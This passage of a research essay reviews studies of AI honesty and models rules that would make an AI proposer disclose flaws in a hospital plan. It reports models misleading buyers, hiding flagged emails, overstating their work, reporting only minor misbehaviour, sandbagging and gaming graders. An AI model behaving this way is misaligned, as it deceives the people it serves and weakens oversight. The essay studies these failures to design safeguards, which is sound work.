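In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had six language models act as sellers. Each model received a list of a product's real features, marketing claims and known defects, and a scripted buyer asked it five factual questions. Fixed rules classified each answer as accurate, misleading or false. Five of the 15 products had no defects, five had one or two notable flaws, and five had several severe ones. For those last five, honest answers would ruin the sale.

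The researchers also varied the instructions, from forbidding manipulation to explicitly allowing it, and the incentive, from "Your performance is not tracked" to 100 points per sale. The severity of the defects had the largest effect on the share of misleading or false answers (0.087 per step on their standardised scale, against 0.026 for the instructions and 0.010 for the incentive). This is partly because a seller with a perfect product has nothing to hide. It also fits the disclosure games in which students reported good numbers and hid bad ones.

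The sellers were fairly honest. All six complied when told not to manipulate, GPT-5.5 hardly changed its answers under any condition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misleading or false answers only 19 per cent of the time when it was allowed to mislead. However, the buyer always asked questions. If the hospital's director asked how many entries the rehearsal lost, she might well get an accurate answer, but she doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

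*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* also gives little reason to predict a model's behavior from its record on other tasks. The researchers ranked the six models by how manipulative they were in each of five tasks, and the rankings were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.055). The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. Six models are too few to measure such correlations precisely, and it isn't certain which models were tested, because the technical settings list older versions beside GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

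*The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a used-car game with a similar design. The seller knows about serious problems with a vehicle, such as a 2016 Ford pickup priced at $18,500. The buyer asks about one issue at a time, and the seller must disclose or conceal it. The researchers note that deceptive sellers often avoid outright lies and instead disclose selectively, play problems down or give evasive reassurance. Much of this is favourable framing, but the game doesn't separate it from silence because the seller has only these two options.

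In another task, Zaman and colleagues came closer to measuring what an AI leaves out. An AI assistant sorted 20 emails for a product manager. Its instructions said that the company had been getting attention over a topic, such as billing complaints, and that messages about it counted against the assistant's performance. The researchers measured how much more often the assistant set aside important messages on that topic than other important messages.

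Claude Opus 4.7 showed no difference in nearly all versions of the experiment. When the instructions allowed hiding, the difference was about 25 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 72 for Llama 3.3 70B, with two other models in between. Llama still showed a difference of about 20 points when instructed never to let the topic affect its decisions. These assistants were following a hint from whoever wrote their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would hide to win. But a company that sells an AI planner could write similar instructions.

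### Haggling over a price

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with the same model playing both buyer and seller. The seller had a minimum acceptable price and the buyer had a maximum. In some trials, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. An AI judge that could see both limits scored how honest the better-informed side was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant lying outright, 1 meant making misleading but technically true claims, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against its own interest.

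All five models scored between 1.01 and 1.26, so they usually misled the other side rather than just staying silent. In one trial, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller misstated its costs twice, once by claiming its lowest price was about a dollar higher than it really was. Sellers who knew both prices still got only 28 to 42 per cent of the gains from the trade, apparently because they gave in to ambitious opening offers from buyers who knew less.

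People expect hagglers to hide how far they will go, so these scores may be weak evidence of how a model would treat a defect that could hurt someone. The buyer and seller also could not check each other's claims. Economists call such communication *cheap talk*, and it allows much less candour than verifiable disclosure.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) measures the honesty of language models against Crawford and Sobel's standard model of cheap talk. Suppose an adviser knows how safe a plan is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and wants the listener's estimate to be 0.12 too high. If the adviser named exact figures, the listener would learn to subtract 0.12, and the adviser would then exaggerate further, until the figures carried no information. The most informative stable arrangement has only two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26", which lead the listener to estimate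 0.13 and 0.63. An adviser whose plan scores exactly 0.26 wants an estimate of 0.38, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages.

With a bias of only 0.01, the arrangement can have seven messages. When nobody can check a biased adviser's claims, vague advice can therefore be the most honest outcome that its incentives allow. If the director couldn't see any rehearsal log, she could learn from the Proposer only roughly how safe the switch was, even if she reasoned perfectly.

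Models sometimes reveal information they are trying to hide. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) describes experiments with a party game in which players share a secret word and try to identify the one player who doesn't know it, without giving the word away. The models identified the outsider but failed to keep the secret. A system that discloses a flaw because it is bad at concealment, rather than because it is honest, may disclose less as it becomes more capable.

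### Training models to win

Developers can also train a model on the choices its audience makes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about the news. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

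| Sales pitches | Extra wins against the untrained model (percentage points) | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, trained on winning pitches | 0.08 | 1.43% |
| Qwen, also trained on comments | 0.52 | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, trained on winning pitches | 6.26 | 2.41% |
| Llama, also trained on comments | 5.93 | 2.60% |

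El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. In their table, these figures come from different versions of the Llama model, and the 14.0 per cent is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products. If they scored one pitch for each, that is a rise from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's larger relative rise, from about 9 pitches to about 15, could be chance too. Qwen became less accurate without winning many more customers, while Llama won more customers and became only slightly less accurate, so the sales results don't show that deception won customers.

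The results for social media are stronger but inconsistent. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent in the version trained on comments, but fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent in Llama's. El and Zou report that misleading or harmful content increased in nine of their ten comparisons, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

One of their examples is closer to the hospital's problem than the percentages are. A product description for a watch case didn't give its material, and the untrained model's pitch didn't mention one. After training on winning pitches, the model wrote of "high-quality materials", and after the second kind of training it claimed that the case was silicone. The "high-quality materials" pitch shows how training on approval can reward a vague claim that is hard to call false. A count of misrepresentations may miss many such claims, so it could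 understate how much the training taught the model to frame products favourably.

El and Zou showed people descriptions that the Llama model wrote before and after the second kind of training, and people preferred the later ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). Two pitches competed to be chosen, as in Sheth's disclosure game, but neither could criticise the other, and no one else could correct a false claim for the people or the simulated customers. The descriptions also didn't include a list of known defects, so the experiment measured whether the models invented good qualities but not whether they admitted bad ones.

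Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model on profit alone, with no reward for deception. Its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points on the four-point scale when they trained it as a seller, and by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer. In one version, the trained seller's average price was more than the buyer was supposed to be willing to pay.

It is less clear that the model learned to lie. In one example, it wrote almost identical polite messages before and after training, and only its offers changed. The researchers attribute the problem more to the offers than to the language, so the AI judge may have scored some hard bargaining as dishonesty.

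They also trained one model in both roles by having it bargain against itself. The seller's honesty still fell, by 0.24 to 0.43 points when neither side knew the other's price, and the two sides together gained less than before training. So an opponent with opposing interests was not enough to make the model candid. But neither side could prove what the other was hiding, whereas a Rival with the rehearsal log could.

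### Debaters who may not change sides

Many studies of AI debate and persuasion include an opponent, but their rules usually leave debaters little room to admit weaknesses. Carro and colleagues, for example, kept each debater to one line of argument so that two truthful models would not converge. The rule makes the debates clearer, but because of it the transcripts can't show how often a debater would have admitted a weakness voluntarily.

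Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a similar rule without an opponent. They told GPT-4.5 to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible while discussing reasoning questions with students, and explicitly allowed it to state falsehoods. Some of the wrong answers were hard to defend coherently. A model that gives up in this situation concedes the whole question, which at the hospital would be like the Proposer telling the director to choose the Rival's plan.

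Admitting that the one-night switch loses entries is different, because the Proposer can still recommend the switch. We therefore can't infer how often models would disclose a flaw from how often they concede in debates. Models that concede less might even disclose more, since a system that never abandons its position may still admit minor faults to make that position more attractive.

The debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* could not choose their sides either. They might still have learned to concede small points if doing so won debates, but the judge's accuracy can't show whether they did.

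### Qualifications in essays

Language models qualify their arguments when they are free to. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,381 essays by models with 1,487 by people, all answering questions from debates in the *New York Times* and *Boston Review*. On *Times* questions with two clear sides, 63.4 per cent of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1 per cent of people's. The exact gap is uncertain because an AI system classified the positions, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 70 per cent of a small sample.

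On one question, whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, models from five companies all made much the same argument, that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. This concedes something to the other side before arguing against it. Only two of the nine human writers made a similar argument.

The models' supporting points were also more general and hedged than people's, which were more often concrete and specific to the topic. Among essays that made the same main argument, 41.0 per cent of people's supporting points were unique, against 9.1 per cent of the models'. The Proposer's sentence beginning "As with any migration of this size" is also general and hedged. It would fit any hospital's plan and leaves out the rehearsal.

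The models had no stake in these debates, so they developed the habit without competition. Competition may strengthen it, though, since a general qualification sounds balanced without conceding much. Kim and colleagues also found that automated evaluators, which try to predict what people prefer, favoured common arguments and model-written essays. Training proposers on such evaluators' ratings could reinforce the same style. But essays on public questions don't require private information, and a model given a test log might write more specifically.

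### Approval and exposure

A training method like El and Zou's would reinforce playing down a flaw whenever that won more often than describing it frankly. However, their sales figures are only weak evidence that this effect is large.

A capable Rival could reverse this by making the softer version lose. The best evidence that models respond to such a penalty comes from another task by Zaman and colleagues, in which two models divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. The rules set an expected penalty for misstating one's valuation. When that penalty exceeded any possible gain from a false claim, the five models that reason step by step almost stopped overstating their valuations. Llama, the only model that doesn't reason step by step, barely changed its behavior.

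In the sales task, by contrast, the promise of points had almost no effect. Zaman and colleagues conclude that an incentive affects behaviour when it changes which action earns the most reward, and has little effect when it only restates a goal the model already has. Telling the Proposer that a Rival will read its plan would change the likely consequences of not mentioning a weakness, so it might work more like the penalty. But the Proposer would have to estimate the chance of being exposed, whereas the model in the token game was told the penalty.

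Exposing a misleading adviser can also make it less persuasive later. When Jones and colleagues told students the right answer after each conversation, the persuasion rate of an adviser that was always wrong fell from 56 per cent in the first conversation to 35 per cent in the fourth, while that of an adviser that was always right rose from 80 to 95 per cent. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser did no worse than the right one, persuading people 48 per cent of the time against 38. A Rival that proved the Proposer wrong would give the director similar feedback if she used the same system again.

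Carro and colleagues also cite some evidence from training. They report that Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers intended, when models were trained through debate than when they were trained with a standard method that uses an AI model's ratings. They also report that debaters trained by Wells and colleagues (2026) became more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the weaker AI model that judged them. A Rival rewarded for winning could likewise learn to make a harmless flaw sound dangerous.

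A weak Rival may not change the result. With the figures in the earlier calculation, if the Rival exposed a hidden flaw only a third of the time, training on the director's decisions would still reward staying silent about it.

El and Zou's experiment could test this with a few changes. Researchers could add known defects to the product descriptions, as Zaman and colleagues did, and let a competing seller comment on each pitch before the customers chose. In some training runs the competitor would see the list of defects, in others it would have to guess them, and in the rest nobody would comment. The researchers could then count how often the trained models stated a defect plainly, played it down or left it out. If the models became more candid only when the competitor had the list, adding a Rival at the hospital would do little good unless it could read the rehearsal log.

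## What rules would make substantive disclosure the best strategy?

In the earlier calculation, favourable framing was the Proposer's best choice when the exposure probability, q, was between 0.375 and about 0.583. A penalty can close that gap. Suppose the Proposer loses 0.2 whenever the Rival exposes a flaw that the Proposer hid or softened. That costs it as much as a fall of 20 percentage points in its chance of approval. A developer could subtract the penalty from the Proposer's score in training. The payoffs become:

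- Silence: 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q
- Favourable framing: 0.74(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.74 − 0.44q
- Substantive disclosure: 0.6

| Exposure probability | Silence | Favourable framing | Substantive disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The penalty lowers the payoffs of framing and silence equally, so framing still becomes better than silence when q exceeds 0.375. But at that point both give a payoff of only 0.575, which is less than disclosure gives. Framing is now never the best choice, and the Proposer switches directly from silence to disclosure once q exceeds one third.

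Any penalty above about 0.13 would remove framing in this way, provided it covers softened flaws as well as hidden ones. If the Proposer lost 0.2 only for silence, framing would be its best choice from about 0.17 to 0.583, a wider range than with no penalty. This could well happen in practice, since Li and Zhang thought investors and courts punish companies for silence more readily than for vagueness.

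The penalty can't make up for a weak Rival. If q were only 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 1.6, more than the value of an approval, for disclosure to be the better strategy.

### Do models respond to payoffs like these?

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models on a similar choice. In one task, a model had to say whether a computer program was correct. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward, b, because no test can prove that a program has no bugs. Answering "buggy" earned a reward, r, only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. When the program was buggy, answering "correct" was a safe way to give false assurance, much like the Proposer's silence.

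If the model finds a working input with probability p, an honest answer earns pr on average. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that honesty would survive training when pr was greater than b. They tested this in seven conditions, using code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no model trained above that threshold ended up dishonest. Some models just below it also stayed honest, because they got better at earning the honest reward before they stopped trying.

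The order of rewards mattered too. When one model was trained with rewards slightly below the threshold from the start, its honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, then recovered to between 20 and 47 per cent by the end. When it first went through a phase that rewarded only answers with valid proof, it stayed at least 67 per cent honest under the same below-threshold rewards. A developer might therefore do better to start with a heavy penalty for concealment and reduce it later.

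These models were reporting on other people's programs and had no rival, so the experiment supports the arithmetic of the threshold more than its application to a hospital plan. When the reward for honesty was too high, with pr three times b, two models called only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs correct, down from 80 and 74 per cent before training.

### Flaws the Proposer didn't know about

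The penalty as described applies to every flaw the Rival exposes, including one the Proposer never found. A Proposer that didn't rehearse its plan can't disclose the lost entries, so it can only say nothing or add a general caution. If the director treats a general caution like any other softened admission, adding one is the better choice once q exceeds 0.375. The penalty would then encourage untested plans full of vague warnings.

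Exempting unknown flaws also gives proposers a reason not to test their plans. In a working paper from the Nottingham School of Economics, Dahm, González and Porteiro model an agency that looks for information a firm has held back and fines the firm if it finds any. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also makes firms search for less information. The hospital could avoid this by requiring every proposer to run the same rehearsal on the hospital's own computers, then penalising proposers only for flaws that appear in their rehearsal logs.

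Penalties can also change how the Judge interprets silence. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages if buyers discover that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are higher or when he is more likely to be caught. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. *No news is good news* (2016) makes the related argument that companies that fear lawsuits announce bad news early, so investors take silence as a good sign.

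The director might likewise trust a silent plan more because she knows that concealment is risky. If that raised an unexposed silent plan's chance of approval from 0.8 to 0.9, the Proposer would not disclose until q reached about 0.43.

### Too many admissions

A proposer trying to avoid the penalty may also admit every trivial flaw it can find. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour, such as using a leaked answer. GPT-5 then read each session and decided which cases the tested model should have reported.

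When reporting was optional, models made about 16 reports for every 100 cases that warranted one. When the instructions tied the model's evaluation to making at least one report, they made about 147. Almost all of the extra reports concerned minor misbehaviour. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models never reported serious misbehaviour, though in one of their examples DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported a serious case but labelled it minor. When models could choose who received a report, they mostly chose an AI monitor or a junior reviewer over senior staff, so the Proposer should probably not choose who reads its disclosures.

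Trivial admissions can mislead the director even if the list includes the worst flaw. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution* reports six experiments on drug advertisements with 3,059 Americans. People judged a drug's side effects to be less severe overall when an advertisement listed minor ones beside the serious ones, and they found the drug more attractive. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* gives heart attack and stroke as examples of serious side effects, and dry mouth and headache as examples of minor ones. The advertisements followed an American rule meant to inform patients. A plan that listed the lost drug doses beside the half-day of training might have the same effect on the director.

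### Naming the harm, its likelihood and what would change the decision

One response is to fix the form that a disclosure takes. The hospital could accept no more than three flaws per plan, worst first, each with the same three parts:

> Some entries made overnight, including drug doses, will be missing, and the new system will not show which. A patient could receive a dose twice. In rehearsal, about one in 200 entries went missing, and we have not found the cause. If nurses cannot keep a paper record overnight, we recommend against approving this plan.

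The last part discourages trivial admissions, because the honest answer for the half-day of training is "nothing". The second part should allow "not tested" as an answer. A proposer that hides a bad rehearsal then has to write a false answer that its log can disprove, instead of just leaving the rehearsal out.

A less specific request for weaknesses may produce a list that leaves out the most serious ones. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report by an AI research system that listed five limitations but omitted the two that invalidated its result. The main finding followed automatically from numbers the system had chosen itself, and the report answered a different question from the one the system was given.

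Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, propose a format close to the hospital's. They checked 435 reports that AI coding systems had written for real software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. They also examined a separate set of claims that the systems had admitted were wrong. Most of these overstated how well the work had gone, though the systems had often done some genuine work and tests.

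In one case, a system tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that a report should state which version it covers, the test conditions, the record that supports the claim and what nobody has checked. They have not tested whether this changes readers' decisions.

The wording of the form matters too. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes on simple factual questions. The model then also admitted to secret objectives that its instructions had told it to hide. Questions about harm worked least well. The researchers suspect that models' earlier training makes them reluctant to call themselves harmful. Starting with multiple-choice questions and moving to open ones worked best. The hospital's form might therefore work better if it began with "How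 many entries did the rehearsal lose?" and left questions about harm until later.

Under this rule, the director must reject incomplete forms and have someone compare the figures with the log. The rule removes vague wording, including the sentence about double-checking "a small number of recent entries". The Proposer can still describe a lesser flaw precisely and leave out the worst one, unless somebody reads the log.

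### Collecting disclosures before the criticism

If a Proposer can see the Rival's criticism before it discloses anything, it can wait and admit its flaw only if the Rival mentions it. If the director treats that late admission like an early one, the Proposer gets 0.8 when the flaw stays hidden and 0.6 when it comes out, or 0.8 − 0.2q on average, where q is the probability that the Rival mentions the flaw. Early disclosure gets 0.6, so waiting is better unless the Rival is certain to mention the flaw.

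A deadline removes the option of waiting to disclose weaknesses. Each proposer would submit its plan and disclosures together, before rivals could see them and write their criticism. The rivals could then concentrate on what the disclosures left out.

Proposers should not see each other's disclosures before the deadline either. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, show that companies threatened with stricter rules voluntarily disclose more, but mostly just enough to prevent those rules. A proposer that saw its competitors admit two small flaws each might likewise decide that two were enough.

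No published experiment seems to have tested such a deadline. Enforcing one would take little judgement from the director, who only has to set a time and record what arrives before it. She should still accept late disclosures, because a proposer may find a serious flaw the next day. She could tell from the log whether it had found the flaw before the deadline.

### Scoring honesty separately from the plan

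Under the first two rules, an admission still makes the Proposer's plan less likely to win. OpenAI has tested a way to avoid this in training. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties.

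A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and its score never affects the reward for the main answer. So if the model being trained cheats on a task and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so it doesn't measure how often the model confessed once it had misbehaved. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the research, reports that when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half of the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations. In the other one, it failed to confess most of its misbehaviour.

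| Outcome in five tests for made-up facts | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Made something up and admitted it | 39.2% |
| Made something up and did not admit it | 2.9% |
| Made nothing up but confessed anyway | 11.0% |
| Made nothing up and did not confess | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model's confessions covered about 93 per cent of its fabrications, but more than one in five confessions were false, so a director would get some false alarms.

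OpenAI also trained the model with a weaker reward model that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it by writing false word counts after its sentences. During the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with an example. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, cheating has the higher expected reward. But a model that cheated can easily show how it did so. If the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than trying to fool it again. Bottman and Oblomkov's threshold rests on the same kind of comparison.

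### The limits of confessions

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal misbehaviour without preventing it. The experiments were also small, and the model can't confess to mistakes it hasn't noticed. Barak and colleagues add that it may answer honestly only the questions people think to ask. In their newer training run, results seemed to get worse on tests of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well.

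A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* raises a more serious objection. If a model says that some mostly harmless thing is the worst thing it did, the grader can verify this only by checking everything else the model did. The Proposer's admission about training is this kind of confession. The word-count experiment avoided this problem because a grader can easily check a failure once somebody points it out.

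Later work has tested or changed parts of the method. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate add-on that is off during the model's main work, so training the reporter can't change that work. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) shows that without a separate reward for accuracy, an AI agent rated its own actions more highly while completing fewer tasks. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question, and that a comparison model with no implanted bad habit invented a specific, sinister-sounding confession.

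The score therefore has to penalise false admissions as well as missing ones. Yang, He and colleagues suggest testing a scoring system on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one should score well for honesty. They built an automatic checker that could help, but warn that training models against an imperfect checker may teach them to evade it.

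### What separation means when somebody has to choose

The hospital can't separate the two scores as neatly as OpenAI did, because the director reads the disclosure in order to choose a plan. The developer can separate them better during training. One grader could score the plan using the rehearsal log, so that the lost entries would lower the plan's score equally whether or not the Proposer mentioned them. Another could score only how well the disclosure matched the log. The Proposer would then lose honesty points by staying silent, without improving its plan score, even if there were no Rival.

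This rule requires the most from the Judge's side, because both graders need a log that the Proposer can't edit. But if a flaw is in the log, the Proposer gains no advantage by staying silent about it, framing it favorably or admitting only a lesser one.

It is less certain whether the habit would last after training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested a model from the line that produced OpenAI's o3. The model broke promises 9 per cent of the time when researchers led it to believe that its grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A Proposer like that might disclose the flaws in its plans during training, then hide them at a hospital where it expected only the director's approval to count. The hospital could reduce this incentive by continuing to check some logs after each decision and telling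 Proposers that it does.
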